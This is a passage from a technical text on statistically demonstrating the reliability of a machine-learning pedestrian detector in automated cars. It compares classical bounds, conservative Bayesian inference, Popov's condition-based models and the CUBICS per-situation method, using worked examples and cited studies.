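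Korhonen and colleagues compare several ways to treat changes to the component itself. In their example, a program fails three times, after successive runs of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tests. Programmers correct it after each failure, and it passes 400 more tests after the last correction. The software engineer David Parnas would count only those 400 tests, because even a small correction can have large effects. That gives an upper bound of 75 failures in 10,000 tests. Treating the program as unchanged and counting three failures in 4,900 tests gives a bound of 16 in 10,000. A Bayesian model in which each correction is equally likely to make the program better or worse gives a 95 percent bound of 20 in 10,000. This model requires an assumption about how large the effect of a correction can be, and nobody has a good basis for making that assumption about a retrained network.

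### Inputs the detector has never met

Next year's pedestrians will include some of a kind missing from the record, such as someone carrying a mattress. A kind of encounter that occurs once in 30,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a record of 30,000 encounters. In an extreme example from Daniels and Tudor, a program that cannot handle leap days starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fails on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that every date occurs only once, so the record never includes future dates and supports no conclusion about them.

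The mattress is less of a problem than the leap day, because oddities like it turn up all year at a fairly steady rate. Statisticians can use the share of past cases whose kind occurred exactly once to estimate the share of future cases that will be of a new kind. Suppose reviewers find 300 of these one-off cases among the 30,000 encounters. About 1 percent of next year's encounters will then be of a new kind. The detector has already handled at least 300 novelties, which at 95 percent confidence limits its failure probability on them to about 1 in 100. One percent of 1 percent is 1 in 10,000, so the carmaker's original bound already allows for such novelties.

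An estimate based on past outputs does not allow for inputs that circumstances have so far kept out of the record, such as 29 February when the record covers no leap year. For example, a new type of mobility scooter may go on sale next spring, or a region may get its first heavy snow in ten years.

The carmaker may not know all the inputs. Ladkin retells an incident in which experimenters jammed GPS signals in part of the North Sea and took a ship through it, and the ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but the makers of its parts found one small component that relied on GPS timing. A neural network can acquire such a dependence in training without anyone knowing. The tags in the carmaker's log cover only the conditions its engineers thought of. If the detector relies on the white stripes of zebra crossings and nobody tagged them, a city with worn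 markings can match the recorded one in road type, light and weather, but the detector will miss more people there.

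## How much failure-free operation is enough

A record can meet every condition for a statistical prediction and still be too short. Under the simple rule, the carmaker needs about 30,000 failure-free encounters to support its limit of 1 failure in 10,000, or one year of driving by its fleet. For a limit of 1 in a million, the same fleet would need a century. Targets for aircraft and for whole automated cars are stricter still, so researchers have long looked for ways to combine other evidence with the operating record.

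### What testing alone cannot show

Designers of civil aircraft often have to keep catastrophic failures of a critical system below one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not find this excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The difficulty is demonstrating that a system meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is then

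*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. It has an even chance of running a billion hours without failure only after it has been observed to run a billion without failure. Daniels and Tudor point out that IEC 61508 itself describes such high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate statistically.

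Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. The wait would be over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies. Carmakers have far more, but a million cars each driven 400 hours a year would take 25 years to accumulate 10 billion hours.

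Another idea is to fix each fault when it causes a failure and extrapolate the improvement. The returns diminish, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. After 40 failures in one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a debugging experiment and found that one program would reach the aircraft target after 23 corrections, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

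*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted such growth models to 528 occasions on which a human driver had to take over from Waymo's software. The models were useful for planning tests, and the better ones predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. The paper still rejects them as a basis for safety decisions, because an update could make the software much worse and the prediction would not change until the next failure.

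The best-known calculation for road vehicles is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously (Fortune, 2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. Waymo had driven almost 275 million driverless miles by July 2026, but with more than one version of its software.

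The pedestrian detector has a much easier target. With one encounter every 40 hours, 1 failure in 10,000 encounters is 2.5 failures per million hours, 2,500 times the rate allowed for the aircraft system. The carmaker can therefore hope to show from field data that the detector meets its target, and earlier evidence might reduce the time this takes.

### Adding earlier evidence

Bayesian inference offers a way to count evidence from before the record began. The assessor describes their uncertainty about the failure probability *p* with a prior distribution, and the record turns it into a posterior. For a sequence of independent successes and failures, the most convenient prior is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. After *r* failures in *n* demands,

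Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + *r*, β + *n* − *r*)

and the expected failure probability is (α + *r*) / (α + β + *n*). The parameters work roughly like counts of failures and successes that the assessor has already seen. Starting from Beta(1, 10,000) instead of Beta(1, 1) reduces the carmaker's requirement by about 10,000 encounters. The same distribution underlies subjective logic, a method of recording belief and uncertainty that some researchers use for driving data.

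The weakness of this method is that the assessor has to specify the whole distribution, and nobody has evidence that detailed. An assessor with little information can choose from more than one standard prior. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the carmaker needs about 30,000 clean encounters to support its claim, the same as under the simple rule. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), it needs only about 19,200. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that when a record contains few or no failures, the choice of prior can strongly affect the conclusion.

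An informative prior can do more harm. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the detector fails on at most 1 encounter in 100,000, and picks a Beta distribution with α = 1 that fits this belief. The fit requires β to be about 230,000, which implies only a one in ten billion chance that the failure rate exceeds 1 in 10,000. With this prior, the carmaker would not need a field record at all. But the assessor never said how the remaining 10 percent of probability was spread over higher failure rates, and the extreme optimism about those rates comes only from the choice of distribution.

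### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids the problem by asking the assessor only for beliefs that they can justify. Researchers first developed it for conventional systems such as nuclear protection software. For a clean record, it works as follows:

1. The assessor states a confidence *a* that the failure probability is at most ε. This is the engineering goal, and it is stricter than the bound *b* that the carmaker wants to claim.
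2. Infinitely many priors agree with that statement. CBI looks for the one that leaves the least confidence in *b* after *n* clean demands.
3. The assessor's confidence *a* must be spread over values up to ε. A clean record is least likely at ε itself, so the worst prior puts all of *a* there.
4. The remaining 1 − *a* lies above ε. Values between ε and *b* would support the claim, so the worst prior puts nothing there. Among the values above *b*, a clean record is most likely just above *b*, so all of 1 − *a* goes there.
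5. Bayes' rule weighs these two points by how well each explains the record.

The least confidence in *b* that agrees with the assessor's belief is then

*a*(1 − ε)^*n* / [*a*(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

Salako and Muhammad point out that nobody has to believe in such an odd two-point prior. An assessor could have held it without contradicting the evidence, so the evidence cannot justify more confidence than that prior gives.

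For the carmaker, *b* is 1 in 10,000, and the engineering goal might be 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the detector meets this goal, the odds start at 9 to 1. The carmaker needs 95 percent confidence, or 19 to 1, so the record has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. Each clean encounter improves them by about 0.009 percent, so 8,300 are enough. The last column of the table assumes the fleet's 30,000 encounters a year.

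| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean encounters needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 | 23 months |
| 50% | 32,700 | 13 months |
| 80% | 17,300 | 7 months |
| 90% | 8,300 | 3 months |
| 95% | 0 | None |

CBI requires the same 30,000 encounters as the simple rule when the assessor's prior confidence is about 56 percent, and more when it is lower. At 95 percent the carmaker needs no record, because the assessor already believes something stronger than the claim. The saving therefore depends entirely on whether the assessor can defend *a*. A shorter record must also still meet other rules, such as ISO 26262's minimum of one year of observation.

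The goal has to be well below the claimed bound. If the assessor is 90 percent confident only of 1 in 20,000, the requirement rises from 8,300 to 14,900. If the carmaker claims a bound stricter than the goal, no clean record will support it. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor's belief gives no reason to think the detector is any better than ε, and CBI adds no assumption that it is.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. Suppose the carmaker has 1,000 clean encounters and wants to know the *expected* failure probability. The two-point prior above gives 1.8 in 100,000. But the worst-case prior for this question puts the remaining 10 percent at about 1 in 1,000, rather than just above 1 in 10,000. That gives 4.9 in 100,000, nearly three times as high, so an analyst who reuses the first prior will mistake an overly optimistic estimate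 for a cautious one.

### Millions of miles, with and without prior confidence

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to the RAND calculation. They assumed that a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe.

| Method | Miles needed without a fatality |
|---|---|
| RAND's classical calculation | 275 million |
| CBI, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
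| CBI, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

Even the lowest figure was more than 50 times the distance any developer had driven by 2016. The method is more practical for less demanding uses, such as vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural areas. With a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles and 90 percent prior confidence in meeting it, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 miles. The classical method needs two to three times as many.

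CBI requires much more evidence after failures. To support a fatality rate 20 percent below that of human drivers after 43 fatalities, a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, while CBI requires 78.9 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues think this difference serves public safety, because the other priors contain unjustified, optimistic assumptions.

### Where the prior confidence can come from

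A developer's past successes are an obvious source of prior confidence, but they support less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product made with the same method as an independent trial. If all *n* earlier products met their goal and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the expected probability that the next one will succeed is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

To reach 90 percent, the carmaker would need eight earlier detectors that all met the goal of 1 in 100,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one detector met it takes about 300,000 failure-free encounters, so all eight would take the fleet 80 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this calculation optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

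Zhao and colleagues base their 90 percent on a different kind of evidence. Their cars have relatively simple safety subsystems that don't use ML, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Strigini (2021) suggests that a simple safety monitor may be perfect in the sense that it has no systematic misses. This is never certain, because the reasoning behind it may contain mistakes, and it is less likely in more complex environments. Such evidence supports confidence in the whole car, but it doesn't help the carmaker show that the detector finds pedestrians, because a reliable radar brake makes the detector's misses less dangerous without reducing how often they happen.

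For the detector, the assessor has to rely on independent tests, studies of the network's robustness, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable detectors. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities, in which experts consider possible outcomes and say how surprising each would be. NUREG-1150, a large US study of nuclear risk, used formal elicitation where data were scarce. Formal elicitation lets others inspect the judgement but does not show that it is correct. If several values of *a* are defensible, the assessor should calculate the result for each. The evidence for *a* must also be separate from the field record, or the same encounters would count twice.

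Uncertainty about the assumptions also increases the number of clean encounters needed. Bloomfield and colleagues list it separately from the doubt that remains after a statistical calculation. Suppose the assessor sees a 2 percent chance that the adjudication or the operational profile is badly wrong. To keep the total doubt within 5 percent, the statistical doubt can then be at most 3 percent. With 90 percent prior confidence, the carmaker would need about 14,200 clean encounters instead of 8,300.

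In 2019 Zhao and colleagues described justifying priors strong enough for the reliability that people want from automated vehicles as an unsolved problem. The prior is easier to justify for a component with a moderate target, but 90 percent prior confidence in a rate of 1 failure per 100,000 encounters would still be hard to defend for a neural network. Prior confidence of 50 percent is easier to defend, but CBI then requires no less failure-free operation than the simple rule.

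### When the detector misses somebody

After a single miss, the simple rule raises the carmaker's requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,000. The requirement rises more under CBI, because the assessor has said only that the detector probably meets the goal, not by how much. CBI therefore assumes the worst case, in which all of the assessor's confidence rests on the detector being nearly perfect. A nearly perfect detector would hardly ever miss anyone, so one miss is strong evidence against it and removes most of that confidence.

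To get a usable answer, the assessor has to state the lowest failure probability a detector could have. If that floor is 2 in a billion, the carmaker needs about 115,700 encounters with only one miss, which would take nearly four years. If the floor is 1 in 10 million, it needs about 76,600. Evidence that all detectors make mistakes therefore shortens the record required after a failure, by raising the floor. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison by Dollár and colleagues of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six data sets, which found persistent errors. Such results can support a floor above zero if the task, sensors and conditions are similar enough.

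Salako and Muhammad then ask whether the type of failure matters. They consider a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm, with probability *P*, or miss a danger, with probability *Q*. The assessor wants a bound on *P* + *Q*. If the record contains no failures, assessors with and without information about failure types need the same number of failure-free decisions.

In one example, a monitor has its first failure after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes the failure type into account then needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who ignores the type. The example uses an extremely strict target of about 1 failure in 10 billion decisions, so these numbers are far beyond any real record.

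The 10 trillion figure assumes that the assessor can justify a floor for each type of failure. If the only floor is for the total, no amount of clean operation will restore the confidence. The assessor could not then exclude the possibility that every monitor good enough to meet the goal raises occasional false alarms but practically never misses a danger. One missed danger would rule out all of these monitors and leave only those that don't meet the goal.

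The carmaker counts false alarms separately, but its misses may also be of two types, because the detector can report a pedestrian too late or not at all. With a floor of 1 in a billion for each type, one miss raises the requirement to about 136,200 encounters, compared with 115,700 if the assessor ignores the type. The gap is small because the carmaker's target is moderate. But with a floor only for the total, the requirement is again infinite. The assessor therefore needs evidence about each type of failure, and the log has to record which type occurred. If it does not, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

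### When more clean data reduce confidence

All of these figures assume that demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad tested this assumption with a Markov model, in which the result of one decision can affect the probabilities for the next. The assessor gives weight η to the independent model and 1 − η to the possibility that results are linked. In their example, the assessor wants to claim at most 1 failure in 100 decisions, and the engineering goal is 1 in 10,000.

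If the assessor is certain of independence, confidence rises steadily as failure-free decisions accumulate. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero. The more weight the assessor gives to independence and to the engineering goal, the longer the two models' results stay close.

The detector that fails only in freezing fog, one winter in five, is four times worse than the carmaker's limit but still has an 80 percent chance of a clean year, meaning one without a failure. A detector with independent failures that exactly meets the goal of 1 in 100,000 has only a 74 percent chance, because it occasionally misses somebody. Each clean year is therefore slightly better evidence for the dangerous detector than for the one that meets the goal.

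Suppose the assessor initially gives a probability of 89 percent to the good detector, 10 percent to an ordinary bad one just above the limit, and 1 percent to the one that fails in fog. After two clean years, confidence that the detector meets the limit reaches 98.7 percent, mainly because the record has ruled out the ordinary bad detector. Confidence then falls slowly, to 97.6 percent after ten clean years and 90 percent after thirty. This fall matters little in practice, because no fleet will keep one detector unchanged that long. It matters more that clean years alone cannot raise confidence above about 98.7 percent. To raise it further, the carmaker needs evidence from driving in fog.

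### Popov's objection

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that CBI is not necessarily conservative, because it treats all miles alike. Popov calls this a "black-box" model. His alternative, a "white-box" model, divides driving into operating conditions and estimates both how common each condition is and how likely an accident is in it. The overall accident probability per mile is then

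*p* = Σ ψ*ᵢpᵢ*

where ψ*ᵢ* is the share of miles driven in condition *i* and *pᵢ* is the accident probability per mile in that condition.

In Popov's invented example, there are five conditions, and the assessor initially expects 10 percent of the miles to be in the most dangerous one. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in that condition. The accident-free miles lower that condition's estimated accident probability from 6.6 to 4.7 in 1,000, but because the condition is more common than expected, its estimated share of driving rises from 10 to 23 percent. The second effect is stronger, so the expected accident probability over all driving rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 in 1,000, and the assessor should be less confident than before despite the accident-free record.

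A black-box model cannot produce this result, because it does not account for where the miles were driven. The table shows the confidence that the accident probability is below two different bounds. The last column differs from Popov's CBI figures because of how he applied the method.

| Bound per mile | Before the 500 miles | White-box | CBI according to Popov | CBI with the belief at the bound |
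|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 41% | 36% | 54% | 41% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 82% | 76% | 93% | 82% |

Popov's 54 and 93 percent result from treating the initial 41 and 82 percent as confidence in a much stricter goal, 1 in 1,000, in which the initial distribution gives only 3 percent confidence. An analyst who applies each belief to the bound it refers to gets no increase from the clean miles. The objection still holds because both corrected figures are higher than those of the white-box model, but the gap shrinks from about 17 percentage points to about 6.

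Popov also finds CBI too severe when accidents do occur. After two accidents in the 500 miles, confidence in the first bound falls to 0.003 percent under CBI, compared with 34 percent under the white-box model. CBI's figure is so low because the example uses a floor of 1 in 100,000, which allows the initial confidence to be based on cars that would almost never have two accidents in so short a distance. A higher floor would make the result less severe, if the assessor could justify one.

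Salako and Muhammad accept that black-box CBI can be more optimistic than a white-box model, but they don't think this refutes CBI. CBI finds the lowest confidence given by any prior that agrees with the same evidence and uses the same statistical model. This guarantee no longer applies once another analyst adds information about operating conditions. They maintain that CBI would have been conservative in Popov's comparison if it had also included those conditions.

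This reply is mathematically correct, but it leaves the assessor with more work than the word "conservative" suggests, because a cautious prior does not compensate for a model that omits something important, such as the difference between a clear afternoon and freezing fog. Popov's model also makes a questionable assumption, that the conditions are unrelated, so a thousand failure-free encounters in light rain are no evidence about heavy rain. A black-box model makes the opposite assumption and in effect counts each failure-free mile as equal evidence about every condition. A pedestrian detector probably falls between the two, since the same network handles all conditions but can have a weakness that appears in only one of them.

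## Estimating failure separately for each driving situation

Suppose the carmaker's detector misses three pedestrians in 30,000 encounters, and all three misses are among the 300 encounters in fog at dawn or dusk. The pooled failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the rate in those conditions is 1 in 100. The pooled rate is correct for the fleet as a whole, but an owner in a foggy valley who has a fifth of their encounters in those conditions can expect about 20 misses in 10,000, twenty times the fleet average.

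Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, calls a single accident rate for all driving conditions clearly implausible, and he objects to CBI on the same grounds. CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, instead makes a separate estimate for each situation and then combines the estimates according to how often each occurs.

### From counts to opinions

Engineers choose the conditions that affect the component, such as weather and time of day, and divide each into a few values. Each combination of values is one situation. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation.

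For each situation, the engineers keep an "opinion", a term from subjective logic. Jøsang (2008), in *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic*, explains why an ordinary probability is not enough. A probability of 0.5 means that something happens half the time, which is very different from having no idea how often it happens. An opinion keeps the two apart by dividing a total of 1 into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

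*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The constant *W*, usually 2 for a yes-or-no question, determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. To get a single expected value, the engineers add part of the uncertainty to the belief:

*E* = *b* + *au*

Here *a* is the base rate, the success probability they would assume without any data.

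In one of Herd and colleagues' experiments, a detector found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk and missed 17. With *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, belief is 5/24 = 0.208, disbelief is 17/24 = 0.708 and uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083. The expected value is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. A Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 18 gives the same result, so at this stage subjective logic is just another notation for the Beta-Bernoulli model with a uniform prior. In that distribution, 95 percent of the probability lies between 0.10 and 0.44, so the uncertainty of 0.083 is not a margin of error.

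Sometimes the driving situation is uncertain, for example when mist is turning into fog. CUBICS then splits each observation between the possible situations. If the car is 80 percent likely to be in mist and 20 percent likely to be in fog, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for mist and 0.2 to the count for fog. It splits successes the same way.

### Combining the situations

The overall expected value is a weighted average, as in Popov's white-box model:

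*E* = Σ ψ*ᵢEᵢ*

where ψ*ᵢ* is again the share of situation *i*. The weights can come from a different place than the data on failures, so engineers can recalculate the result for a new mix of conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) similarly treats a change of season as a change in the distribution of scenarios.

The table applies the formula to clear days and to fog at dawn or dusk, two situations from Herd and colleagues' data. It shows the expected recall (the share of people the detector finds), assuming the share of each situation is known exactly.

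| Fog at dawn or dusk | Clear day | Expected recall | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.65 | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.58 |

The mix in the first row is close to that of the recorded cases. As the share of fog grows, the expected recall falls and the range widens, because more of the result depends on the 22 foggy cases. A pooled count would give about 0.65 for all three rows.

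Engineers need to estimate the weights as carefully as the counts. CUBICS can calculate each situation's weight, its share of all encounters, by multiplying the shares of its conditions, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. If 2 percent of encounters are in fog and 10 percent are at dawn or dusk, multiplication gives 0.2 percent for the combination. But fog often forms around dawn. If half of the foggy encounters happen at dawn or dusk, the true share is 1 percent, and multiplication gives the most dangerous situation a fifth of its proper weight. Engineers can avoid this error by counting the combinations directly.

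### What the experiments found

Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS on a simulated pedestrian detector in the eight situations defined by rain, wind and time of day. They gave each situation a known failure rate, started with almost complete uncertainty about the rates, and ran 5,000 cycles. The estimates converged on the true rates, quickly for common situations and slowly for rare ones. The simulation used a constant failure rate in each situation and always identified the situation correctly, so the result confirms that the calculation works under those assumptions but doesn't test whether they hold in practice.

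For the second experiment, they trained YOLOv12, a fast object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled street images. They evaluated it on the collection's 10,000 validation images, which are labelled by weather and time of day.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
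| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall is almost the same as the recall on clear days, so it doesn't show that the detector might miss three quarters of the people in fog. Even the top of the fog range, 0.44, is well below 0.65, so the 22 cases suggest that the detector is worse in fog, but they are too few to show how much worse. They may also come from only a few images, which would make them less independent than the calculation assumes.

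These images are a labelled benchmark, not a shadow-mode record, so nobody had to work out afterwards whether a person was there. The mix of weather reflects how the collection was assembled, not the conditions any fleet drives in. Recall is also calculated over labelled people rather than encounters, so it is not a rate of dangerous failures. The experiment does show that a pooled figure can hide poor performance in one situation.

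Herd and colleagues also varied the base rate *a* from 0.1 to 0.9. On clear days the expected recall stayed at 0.650, while in fog it rose from 0.217 to 0.283. The collection contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple count gives a recall of zero, whereas CUBICS gives an expected value of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. The CUBICS estimate seems more sensible for a single case, but most of the 0.33 comes from the assumed base rate.

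### Mislabelled weather

In another test, Herd and colleagues relabelled up to half of the clear-day cases as harder situations, to imitate a car that misjudges the weather. The estimate for snowy nights, which already had plenty of data, changed moderately. The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk rose visibly after even a small error. Uncertainty increased as wrong cases accumulated, and they concluded that mislabelling mostly blurs the differences between situations without making the results falsely precise.

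Their formula implies the opposite, because uncertainty depends only on the number of cases. Every case added to a situation reduces the uncertainty, whether or not the case belongs there. Moving 1 percent of the clear-day cases, about 42, into the fog count raises the expected recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51 and cuts the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. Fog still looks worse than clear weather, but the gap in recall shrinks from 0.40 to 0.14, and the estimate appears more reliable.

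Splitting each case between situations by probability doesn't prevent this. If the car assigns each of the 4,242 clear-day cases a 99 percent probability of being clear and a 1 percent probability of being foggy, the fractions again add 42 cases to the fog count, nearly twice the number of real fog cases. The carmaker should therefore have reviewers check the weather label of every case in a rare situation, and leave out cases that are only slightly likely to belong there.

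### Does pooling hide uncertainty about the average?

Herd and colleagues also combined all the situations in the proportions found in the images. For people, the expected recall was again 0.653, necessarily, because the average of the situations, weighted by their number of cases, is the overall average. The uncertainty, however, was 21 times the pooled value for people and between 15 and 25 times for bicycles, cars and trucks. They interpret this as uncertainty that the pooled estimate hides.

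The way CUBICS combines opinions probably explains most of the difference. It uses an operation called deduction. In 2013, Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues had shown in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* that the uncertainty deduction produces no longer corresponds to the statistical variance. Deduction roughly takes a weighted average of the situations' uncertainties. A situation with *nᵢ* of the *N* cases has an uncertainty of about 2/*nᵢ* and a weight of about *nᵢ*/*N*, so it contributes about 2/*N* whatever its size. With *k* situations the total is about 2*k*/*N*, which is *k* times the pooled value. Combining five kinds of weather with three times of day gives 15 situations, and so about 15 times the pooled uncertainty.

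Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the true variance confirms this for the clear-day and fog cases. Deduction gives about 2.3 times the pooled uncertainty, but the true variance is almost exactly the same as for the pooled count. A pooled estimate is therefore not overconfident about the average as long as the mix of conditions stays the same and the cases are independent. It is misleading when applied to one situation or to a different mix. An assessor who needs a bound on the overall failure rate should use a method that preserves the variance, such as the replacement for deduction that Kaplan and colleagues propose.

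### How many situations a record can support

Each added condition multiplies the number of situations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests stop-sign detection at three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, combined with four adversarial conditions such as obstructions, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, list conditions for automated valet parking, including five bands of fog and five of ambient light. Together with rain, snow, speed and the car's own lighting, these give 1,350 combinations.

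If the carmaker spread its 30,000 encounters evenly over 1,350 situations, each would contain about 22, as many as the fog case, and the prior would dominate the result. With *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, the prior acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to every situation. Even if the detector never missed anyone, the expected failure probability in each situation would be 1 in 24, or about 4 percent. With 15 situations of 2,000 encounters each, it would be about 5 in 10,000, compared with 0.3 in 10,000 for the pooled count. These differences come entirely from the imaginary failures, since the detector and the record are the same in each calculation.

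Assuming a lower base rate of failure would remove most of this effect, but the carmaker would have to justify that rate for each situation. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models instead, in which similar situations share some of their evidence. Someone then has to decide how much evidence to share, and sharing too much would again hide the situations where the component performs poorly.

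Data on rare situations also accumulate slowly. If 1 percent of encounters are in fog at dawn or dusk, the fleet records 300 of them a year. Supporting the limit of 1 in 10,000 for that situation would require 30,000 clean encounters, which would take a century. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take ten years, and a failure rate within that limit would add at most 1 in 100,000 to the average over all encounters.

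Which of these limits is appropriate depends on what the carmaker claims. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, distinguishes a claim that holds in every condition within the ODD from a claim about the average. The average is much easier to demonstrate, but developers who rely on it may be tempted to neglect rare, dangerous conditions. Popov compares this to the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the risk assessment treated extreme tsunamis as too unlikely to justify a higher seawall.

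The carmaker's third option, which Herd and colleagues also recommend, is to exclude fog from the ODD, let the detector brake only in situations with enough evidence, and collect more data in the others. This is probably the most useful result of dividing the record, because the carmaker can use the detector on clear days without waiting for data from the rarest weather. However, the car must then recognise fog reliably, or the detector could brake in the conditions where its record is weakest.

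### Old data and unlisted conditions

CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose a detector misses 9 pedestrians in its first 9,000 encounters in a situation, a rate of 0.1 percent. Then the glass in front of the camera gets scratched, and it misses 10 in the next 1,000. The combined rate is 0.19 percent, less than a fifth of the current rate of 1 percent. Herd and colleagues suggest discounting old data, which would make the estimate respond faster but limit how much evidence can accumulate. If the carmaker halved the weight of its existing data every year, its 30,000 annual encounters would never add up to more than 60,000.

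Conditions that nobody listed are a harder problem. Herd and colleagues give the example of failures that cluster among people in dark clothing at night. If engineers divide the record only by weather and time of day, they average these misses with successful detections of brightly dressed people, and the failure rate within the situation is no longer constant. Adding a new situation after discovering such a cluster helps to improve the detector, but the misses that prompted the addition are poor evidence for the failure rate in that situation. The carmaker should estimate that rate from later encounters.

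*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded measurements to define the operational design domain (ODD), instead of a hand-made grid. The method calculates how close a new combination of measurements is to each recorded one, and treats it as outside the ODD if it is too far from all of them. This can detect an unusual combination of familiar measurements, such as low sun during heavy rain, even if nobody has listed it. But the method works only for conditions the car measures.

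### A different profile for each car

Popov's white-box model is closely related to CUBICS. It uses a Beta distribution for the accident probability in each condition and a Dirichlet distribution for the operational profile. The Dirichlet extends the Beta to several shares that add up to one. Unlike CUBICS's deduction, which preserves only the average, the model then calculates the full distribution of the overall accident probability, so an assessor can find the chance that this probability exceeds a limit.

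Popov also uses data from all cars of the same model to estimate the accident probability in each condition, but estimates the mix of conditions separately for each car. In the invented example with 500 accident-free miles, five cars drive 100 miles each. One drives 7 miles in the most dangerous condition and another drives 45. With the fleet's accident data and each car's own mix of conditions, their expected accident probabilities are about 1.9 and 2.6 in 1,000 miles. Using only the second car's data would give 3.0 for that car. The carmaker could use such calculations to warn individual owners, such as the one in the foggy valley, instead of recalling every car.

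No one has yet tested the method on real data. Popov found that accident databases from the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail. The method relies on cars assigning every mile to the right condition. It also assumes that conditions are unrelated, which can make the result too optimistic because a single fault may cause failures in several of them. Popov's calculations show that strong positive correlation between conditions makes high overall accident rates more likely.

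### Dividing the inputs themselves

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same weighted sum but divide the space of possible inputs, rather than the driving conditions, into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in operation, then test the network on random inputs from the cell to see how often it misclassifies them.

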